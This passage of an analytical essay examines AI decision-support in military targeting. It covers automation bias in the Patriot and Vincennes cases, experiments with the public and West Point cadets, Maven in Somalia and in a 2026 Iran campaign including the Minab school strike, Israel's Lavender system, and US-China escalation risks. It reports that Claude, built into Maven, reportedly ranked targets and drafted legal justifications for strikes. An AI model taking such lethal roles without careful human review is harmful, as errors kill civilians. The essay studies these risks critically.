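| Hurried review | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 40 |
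| Hurried review, better software | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Hurried review, better software, more targets | 5,000 | 50 | 20% | 40 |

The third row supports a fair reply to the critics, which is that a force can have worse reviewers and still make fewer mistakes if the software improves enough. But the gain disappears if the headquarters uses the software to process five times as many targets. An advocate could answer that this force also finds far more real targets for each mistake. That is true, but it does not reduce the harm to people in the 40 places targeted by mistake.

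Reviewers who are told to be suspicious may also reject correct recommendations. If they reject one in ten of the 950 in the first row, the force loses 95 real targets, some of which may be launchers about to fire.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace much of the failure to the Army's own choices. The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode because it was faster, and official guidance made this the default, citing how little time crews have to decide about a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it.

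In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a person in the loop confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", according to Breaking Defense. The battery that hit the F-18 fired after the Army had introduced new safety measures to put people firmly in control.

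The crews' trust in the system was also better suited to a war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly aircraft. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about four in five alarms would have been wrong. That error rate is hypothetical, and many of those aircraft never flew near a battery. But the example shows that how far a crew should trust an alarm depends on the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft, even if the software doesn't change.

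### The Vincennes and a correct reading

In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The Navy, unlike the Army, trained its people to put their own judgment ahead of the system's output.

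Accounts of the case conflict. An article published by the Stanley Center claims that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much, which would make the *Vincennes* another case of automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and draws on analysis of the incident. It isn't clear that the crew consciously overrode the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected it. If the operators misread the display, "algorithm aversion" describes the case only loosely. Either way, extreme stress didn't make them defer to the machine. They saw the attack they were expecting, much as one would predict from Boyd's account of orientation.

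The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a rival explanation for both cases. In *Machine Failing* (2024) he argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to such accidents. His evidence includes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they assumed that operators would not leave the computer running that long. Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors. If he is right, training crews to be more sceptical would have helped little, because they could not see the fault on the screen.

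### Testing the public, then West Point cadets

These accidents show that both faults can kill, but not how common either is. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as wing and tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In most test rounds, an adviser gave its own answer after the participant had answered, and the participant could switch or not. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them, and whether its answer was right.

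People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that people with a little knowledge are the most prone to over-reliance. The pattern is plausible, but few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Switching also does not always indicate bias, because some of the advice was right.

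In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, and only the cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer.

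| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI contradicted the participant | 1,592 | 516 |
| Participant followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Participant rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful for a commander because it covers only cases where the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This result counts against the view that military people are especially inclined to obey machines, which the researchers had treated as a serious possibility.

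It is much less certain whether military education caused the difference, and the researchers say their study can't establish the cause. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made people far more familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they received a small amount of course credit. None was yet a commissioned officer, and a survey about pictures of aircraft doesn't put people under the pressure of a real strike.

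The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (after 8.5% of recommendations) than when it was described as still in training (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the description was no guide to accuracy, though relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in most settings. A staff might likewise trust software because they were told it was thoroughly tested, when the tests were nothing like the war they are fighting.

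### Reluctance to change an answer

In both groups, participants rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. The 44% for cadets is a share of all contradictions, including those where the AI was wrong, so their rejection rate for correct contradictions was higher. If the AI was right in half of the contradictions, the cadets rejected about 89% of the correct ones.

But this is poor evidence that cadets dislike algorithms, because they switched their answers about as rarely after AI recommendations (6.5%) as after recommendations from human analysts (6.1%). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. That confidence may also explain part of the good result on automation bias, since people who seldom change their answers will seldom switch to a wrong one.

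The order of events matters because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software usually sees the machine's label first and may never form an independent view. The Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept" over and over had no first answer to defend. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the label might protect against this, but it would use up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

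The experiment also couldn't test the effect of consistent accuracy. The advice was often wrong, and with only ten test rounds, participants couldn't build up trust over months of good results. It didn't test errors of omission either, because participants always answered before they received advice.

An Australian experiment, reported by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, used a task closer to a decision to shoot. In it, 81 trainee officers watched short video clips in which a stranger carrying a weapon, camera or phone approached friendly soldiers, and decided whether to fire a remote weapon. Some clips had labels like those recognition software would produce, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees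 decided correctly.

With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. If a warning has that effect, it prevents over-reliance by making the software useless. The trainees could also see the stranger directly, whereas a reviewer looking at a blurred shape in a satellite image has much less evidence for checking the label.

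### What officers say about trust

Researchers have surveyed higher-ranking officers about their trust in AI but have not observed them using it. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the military's future generals and admirals. He presented them with hypothetical AI systems that varied in nine ways, including precision, degree of human control, purpose and regulation, and asked how much they trusted each one (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*).

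On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when people kept some control, when its purpose wasn't lethal and when international rules governed it. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members uncritically defer to machines. In an earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (2024), he described service members as doubtful about the merits of working in teams with machines.

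These preferences are reasonable, but they don't predict how the same officers would behave at the end of a long shift. An officer who wants human control can still approve the fortieth target without looking at it. The officers also prefer precise systems, but people in Lyell and Coiera's review checked consistently accurate systems too little.

### Over-reliance when time is short

Commands that want to move faster lack evidence on how time constraints affect automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn treat the link between the two as well established by earlier research, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that time constraints, workload and stress can worsen or reduce the bias.

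In the nine-country experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined a shorter time limit with pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Relying on advice is reasonable when the wing is hidden. The harder rounds also increased switching after human advice, by about 4.1 points, so they seem to have made people more willing to take advice in general. The West Point figures on automation bias exclude the harder rounds.

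Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer for AI, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that as the OODA loop shortens, commanders have less time to understand the reasoning behind a recommendation. He expects inexperienced leaders to defer more than veterans. These are opinions, and even if commanders do have less time, they might accept the recommendation, reject it or fall back on what they expected to see.

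A direct test would give serving officers software that is right 98% of the time, let them use it for several weeks, and then vary the time they have for each target. None of these studies did this, so the fear of automation bias in fast decisions is reasonable but unproven, and no one knows how large the effect would be. The cadets' results are a good reason not to assume that officers will accept whatever the screen shows. For a command that must decide quickly, though, the Patriot case is probably the better guide, because its crews worked under real deadlines with a system they had learned to trust.

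Kahn and colleagues accept that if standing procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results could be bad even if the operator has no bias. Kahn is hopeful that militaries can manage the problem better than companies do, because they control their users' training, doctrine and testing. The Army had that control over its Patriot crews in 2003 and had used it to make automatic engagement the default.

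## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia and Iran

Two campaigns provide some evidence of how well targeting software works in a war, which experiments with cadets can't show. In Somalia, the US military deployed an early version of Maven in December 2017, so researchers can compare the two years before with the two years after. In Iran, from February 2026, American forces used a far more capable version in a campaign that struck more than 13,000 targets. Neither case is a controlled test, and the Pentagon has not released the records that would settle the most important questions.

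### Somalia before and after Maven

The 2017 version of Maven relied on computer vision, software that recognises objects such as vehicles in images and video. Its developers first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The military then introduced it at Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which takes the date from Katrina Manson's reporting. Shabibi wrote this analysis for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, and for The Intercept, which published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is simple division.

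| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from striking more often and 19 from more deaths per strike. If Maven worked as intended, one would expect more strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets sooner.

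The higher toll per strike is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. Even if strikes had become no more dangerous to civilians, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one between one in seven and one in five.

Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Around the same time, it loosened the rule that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 attacks in Trump's first term, against 48 in Barack Obama's eight years. These decisions could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each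 one even without software.

Shabibi acknowledges most of this, and writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The analysis therefore doesn't show that Maven caused the extra deaths, although its headline suggests it did. It concludes more modestly that no evidence supports advocates' claim that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That is correct, but looser rules could have hidden an improvement, so the data don't show that accuracy stayed the same either. Palantir replied that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians, but the summary of its reply includes no data.

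The death counts are also in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020, US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. The command has since confirmed five deaths in total. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. The 25 and 79 deaths in the 2026 analysis add up to 104 in four years. That exceeds the lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the analysis apparently includes some incidents with weaker reporting.

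The early software was poor by current standards. According to Manson's book, the first models correctly detected objects less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models were trained on footage from there. Either way, the data from Somalia are weak evidence of how the version used in 2026 performs.

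Africa Command could settle much of this by comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that didn't. But it stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Officials have occasionally linked Maven to particular strikes elsewhere. Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

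A strike in Syria shows how better detection can lead to harm. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

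If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander was wrong to treat it as hostile. Goldfarb and Lindsay call these two steps prediction and judgment. The commander had to make that judgment in the middle of a raid only because Maven had found the vehicle.

### What Maven did in Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, collects several of the claims about its speed in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The claims have different origins:

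| Claim | Origin | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Press reports | How many the military had selected before the war |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Central Command fact sheet | How many strikes hit what planners intended |
| Hours or days of work cut to seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | Which work he meant |
| Threat warnings to aircrews cut from 20 or 30 minutes to 2 or 3 seconds | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command | How often the warnings were right |
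| Hours of staff work on target lists cut to minutes | Anonymous people familiar with a Pentagon review, via Bloomberg | How much checking the staff still did |

None of these figures comes from a software vendor, but none comes from an independent test either.

The first day's rate of a thousand targets, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how quickly people made targeting decisions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets in Iran, which the US has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Much of the first day's bombing probably came from that list. After the first day, the average fell to about a third of the opening rate. The 1991 air campaign against Iraq had opened in much the same way.

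Conley's figure is the best evidence for the value of speed. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 100 to 150 nautical miles in 20 or 30 minutes, so under the old system a crew could have passed an Iranian missile battery before hearing about it. In the three seconds the new system takes, the aircraft covers a quarter of a nautical mile. The faster warning doesn't reduce anyone's time to think, because the delay was in relaying the message and the pilot still decides how to respond. False warnings would be a drawback, but usually a smaller one than flying into a missile's range.

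Cooper's claim is vaguer. He said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is almost the definition of decision superiority in *Joint Vision 2020*. He didn't specify whether he meant searching ten thousand documents in seconds or choosing a target in seconds, which are very different achievements.

Accounts agree that Maven helped to identify and prioritise targets and recommended weapons, but they differ on the role of Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance, partly on its own, and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents. Brennan calls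 it "an additional reasoning layer", which could fit either description.

A model that ranks targets applies a standard for what is worth destroying. If it also drafts the legal justification, the reviewing lawyer reads an argument for the strike before forming an opinion. Without an official description of Claude's role, outsiders can't tell how many targets it ranked or whether anyone relied on its legal drafts.

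### Thirteen thousand targets without a settlement

Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power abroad. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Both could be right, because an air force can destroy many launchers and ships without changing a government's policy. But Cooper was judging his own command's campaign, and his standard was loose, because almost any heavy bombing degrades an enemy to some extent.

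Finding targets faster does little good once the important ones are out of reach, and some officials saw this limit early. In April, a Pentagon official told Politico that the military could keep striking steadily less valuable targets until the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, firmly controlled the government and felt justified in fighting an endless war. A former official added that the remaining missiles were probably in fortified bunkers. UNIAN's *У США закінчуються цілі для ударів в Ірані*, a Ukrainian report of these remarks, also cites American intelligence that Iran had kept up to half of its launchers and drones.

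A ceasefire began on 18 June but collapsed in early July, and American forces then bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz for about two weeks. In late July Cooper reportedly advised ending the strikes. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he told officials in Washington that few targets were left on the military's list. NV's *Командующий войсками США на Ближнем Востоке считает, что бить по району Ормузского*, which gives a fuller account of the Axios report O'Connor used, indicates that he meant the list for the Hormuz campaign. About 20% of the targets designated for Epic Fury had not been hit, and he suggested that returning to major combat could deal with them.

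After about two weeks, the United States had run out of useful targets for its limited campaign, though not of things to bomb. Other limits on the campaign also had little to do with the speed of decisions. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) adds that diplomacy led by Oman and a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, influenced President Trump's decision to pause the strikes.

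*Trump aides seek 'quiet' in Iran war but say attacks may intensify* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reported that the pause had ended and the two countries were attacking each other again on the night before 2 September. According to O'Connor, Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November and keeping most oil tankers out of the strait. American officials told Politico that Iran seemed content to wait while rising oil prices put pressure on Trump. Iran had shifted the war into a contest where quick targeting gave the United States little advantage.

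Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, they focused on outputs, such as the number of targets struck, and neglected the strategic considerations that a meaningful victory depends on. The record of the war fits this charge, but the interview contains no evidence from inside the leaders' discussions to show what they believed. Cooper, at least, had recognised the limits of bombing by July.

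A defender of Maven can answer that the software was never meant to handle strategy. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their designers intended, and Feldstein himself says the systems don't address whether more strikes bring success. The AI critic Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, similarly writes that AI seems to have helped with operations but not with strategy. It would also be unfair to blame AI for an old problem. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treats the war as one more failure of strategic air power, which disappointed its advocates long before AI.

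This defends the software well but does little to defend the argument for buying it. Premise 5 is that a force that keeps the initiative wins campaigns. If American forces kept the initiative throughout, then keeping it did not win this campaign. If they lost it when Iran closed the strait, then acting faster did not preserve it, which counts against premise 4. Advocates can still say that the campaign would have gone worse without AI, and Conley's aircrews are a reason to believe them. They can also say that speed cannot achieve an impossible aim. But then speed is only as valuable as the strategy it serves, which is a much weaker claim than the one in most official statements.

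### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Investigators found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had struck, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry in September put the number of children killed at 123. In late November, O'Connor reported 156 civilians killed, including 120 children.

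The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation, on land that had once been part of the military compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the two. Images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website, but the main US targeting database still listed the site as military.

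In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to officials familiar with the inquiry cited in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database. O'Connor may be referring to this when he mentions "ignored warnings", though the people who approved the strike may never have seen the analyst's note.

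Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, argued in March that people, not AI, were to blame. People had compiled the target list, missed the changes in the images, and failed to find a school that appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since it can compare images and search public information on a scale human staffs can't match.

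The reports from September complicate this account but do not refute it. Officials told Bloomberg that Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven had helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, and none of their members reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

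If these officials are right, this was an unusual case of automation bias, because the staff relied on the lack of a warning from the software rather than on a wrong answer. They took this to mean the data were sound, but the software may never have been designed to check them. In Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's terms, this was an error of omission, since the staff could have looked at recent images themselves.

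Minab also supports the case for JADC2. An American computer system already held the fact that could have saved the children, and the data integration that JADC2 promises might have brought it to the people choosing targets. But integration and speed are separable. A force could connect its databases and use the time it saved to examine each site again. Central Command appears to have had faster processing without the connection needed to deliver that fact.

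This target also did not require a quick decision. Speed is valuable against missile launchers because they can drive away, but this compound was fixed. Planners had a reason to strike many sites at once, before Iran could disperse its forces, but they could have left a doubtful site for the second day. Checking the targets would not have taken long either. Searching public sources for five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which seven people could complete in one 12-hour day.

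Much of this account comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon began its inquiry in March and had not published its findings by late November. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting gives no reason to think an AI system decided to attack the school. But the reporting does not establish whether Maven ranked the site or only displayed it, whether Claude summarised any document about it, who gave the final approval, or how long that person looked at the target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a person had verified the target, and have received no public answer.

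Legal responsibility doesn't depend on those details. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The finding is not binding. The White House responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### Minutes, seconds and unchallenged assumptions

Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target, and that mistakes will follow. No one has published review times for the Iran campaign that would confirm this.

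A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, an Israeli system that used AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers said they knew at the time that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides may be partly right, because officers can skip an examination that the army requires. The officers spoke anonymously and the military has not released records of review times, so outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second reviews were, but if the officers' account is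 accurate, even those decisions had a person in the loop.

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the research organisation CNA and advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, is less concerned with whether a person or a machine decides. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can make such errors faster. Lewis sees the biggest risk in not assessing the effects of AI-assisted operations afterwards, because the military then can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

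His account fits Minab better than simply blaming AI does. People had made the false assumption several years earlier, and the faster process led to a missile launch without anyone questioning it. His account also fits a case that CNN reported in September, as summarised in Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*. Intelligence produced with AI led American officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake only after moving forces to compel an inspection.

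Lewis adds that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. After Minab, Palantir built tools into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag facts that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. By September, the software could do at least part of what Central Command's staff had wrongly assumed it was doing in February.

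## What happens when both sides speed up

Iran never came close to matching the speed of American targeting and resisted by other means, but China is trying to match that speed. Decision advantage is relative, so if American and Chinese headquarters both cut the time for a decision from an hour to six minutes, neither gains a lead, and both have 54 fewer minutes in which somebody might notice a mistake.

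### The race as a simple game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to command at a careful pace or a fast one. A side that is faster than its rival gains 3 points, and the slower side loses 3. Haste costs any side that chooses it 1 point, for the errors it makes with less time to think. The American score comes first in each cell:

| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
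| **US careful** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **US fast** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States scores higher by being fast whatever China does (2 rather than 0, or −1 rather than −3), and the same is true for China. Both therefore hurry and score −1, although both would score 0 if neither hurried.

More generally, let *a* be the gain from being the faster side, *b* the loss from being the slower one, and *c* the harm from haste. A side does better by hurrying against a careful rival if *a* > *c*, and against a fast one if *b* > *c*. The dilemma needs both conditions. If only the second holds, each side prefers to stay careful as long as it trusts the other to do the same, but fear that the other will hurry is enough to start a race. Reassurance could prevent such a race, but it is hard to provide because satellite images cannot show how long a foreign general spends on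 a decision.

The dilemma disappears if *c* is close to zero, as when software only removes copying between screens. It also weakens when *b* is small because a side loses little by waiting. A government with a missile submarine hidden at sea, for example, can retaliate as effectively tomorrow as in the next ten minutes. This point is central to Horowitz's (2026) argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He expects states confident of their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting.

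The same technology could erode that protection. The launcher-hunting that JADC2 is meant to speed up would also help an attacker find mobile nuclear missiles, and Horowitz also discusses AI-assisted tracking of submarines. He doubts that either would work reliably soon. Mobile launchers can move before a strike arrives, and tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors and better batteries. But a government might hurry because it fears losing its missiles, even if its rival could not find them.

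The game also understates the danger because it assumes that each side's haste harms only that side, whereas a mistaken attack can drag both into a war. A general who weighs only the harm to his own side will hurry more than he should.

### China's multi-domain precision warfare

The Chinese counterpart to JADC2 is multi-domain precision warfare, which writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) began to describe in 2021 as a "core operational concept". According to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA would link its sensors, communications and command systems to find and attack weak points in the American system. Big data and AI would help commanders process information and decide quickly. This resembles "sense, make sense, act", but the PLA wants to organise its forces under centralised command, while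 the Pentagon asks for mission command.

Some Chinese writing goes further. The EurAsian Times (2026) cites research by Arran Hope on articles in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which describe decisions moving from "carbon-based" to "silicon-based" and even towards a "human-out-of-the-loop" model. The military author Chai Shan imagines uncrewed aircraft fighting under AI decision-making and management systems, in a text reported by The Washington Times (2026). These forecasts and slogans are poor evidence of what Chinese officers are allowed to do now. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* notes that Pentagon analysts think China is still developing the concepts and capabilities for such warfare.

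The PLA also writes a good deal about slowing a war down. The Pentagon reports that PLA texts on "war control" call for managing the timing, pace and scale of escalation, and for fighting short wars with limited aims. The Pentagon sees growing confidence in these writings that the PLA can escalate with conventional weapons and keep the result under control. That confidence is worrying if both sides will be moving too fast to have much control over escalation.

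American officials have used the competition to show that CJADC2 is worthwhile. *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) reports that when the Pentagon announced the first version in February 2024, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments behind it, told reporters that the department was changing at a speed "rivaling any potential competitor". Demarest describes the Chinese concept as China's version of CJADC2 "or a countermeasure". If it is partly a countermeasure, then American speed helped to produce the threat that now justifies further acceleration. Each side influences the other, since PLA researchers study American strategy documents and argue that Chinese strategy must respond to them.

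The officials may still be right to pursue speed, because in a prisoner's dilemma a side that slows down alone does worse. But they present the race as something to win and rarely discuss what the United States gains if China keeps up.

### How haste could widen a crisis

Suppose American software detects Chinese missile crews leaving their barracks during a dispute over Taiwan, and recommends moving aircraft to smaller airfields. Chinese software classifies the move as preparation for an attack and recommends sending the launchers to their firing positions. American software counts this as confirmation of its first warning. A person may approve every step, and each may be a sensible precaution. If each step takes an hour, the first four take four hours, which gives the two presidents time to telephone each other. If each takes five minutes, the first four take 20 minutes, and the presidents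 may not yet know that they need to talk.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives a reason to doubt this story. Wars are rare, so software trained on past deployments should usually predict that the next deployment is routine. That holds for a simple predictor, but the designers of a warning system will probably make it more sensitive, because a system that never predicted an attack would be useless.

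A pause also helps only if the two sides can reach each other. The PLA refused a meeting with the US defense secretary in November 2024 and ignored a call request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff late that year. Regional commanders from the two countries had spoken by video in September, though, and officials met in October to discuss crisis communications. The Pentagon has since promised to open more channels, but channels that take days to arrange a call will not help in a crisis that develops in an hour.

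Horowitz also warns that leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons before the incoming missiles land, or give subordinates advance authority to launch. He gives the counterarguments that nuclear planners already allow for sudden conventional defeat and that leaders dislike limiting their own options.

### Wargames with human players

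Wong, Yurchak and colleagues ran an early wargame on the subject for the research organisation RAND, and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They called the work exploratory, and it covered conventional crises. A single game can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is or whether slower systems would have avoided it.

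CSIS criticised earlier wargames on AI and escalation as only illustrative, and in 2023 ran two games as a randomised experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised one nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other had to act without knowing them. The organisers had secretly scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did.

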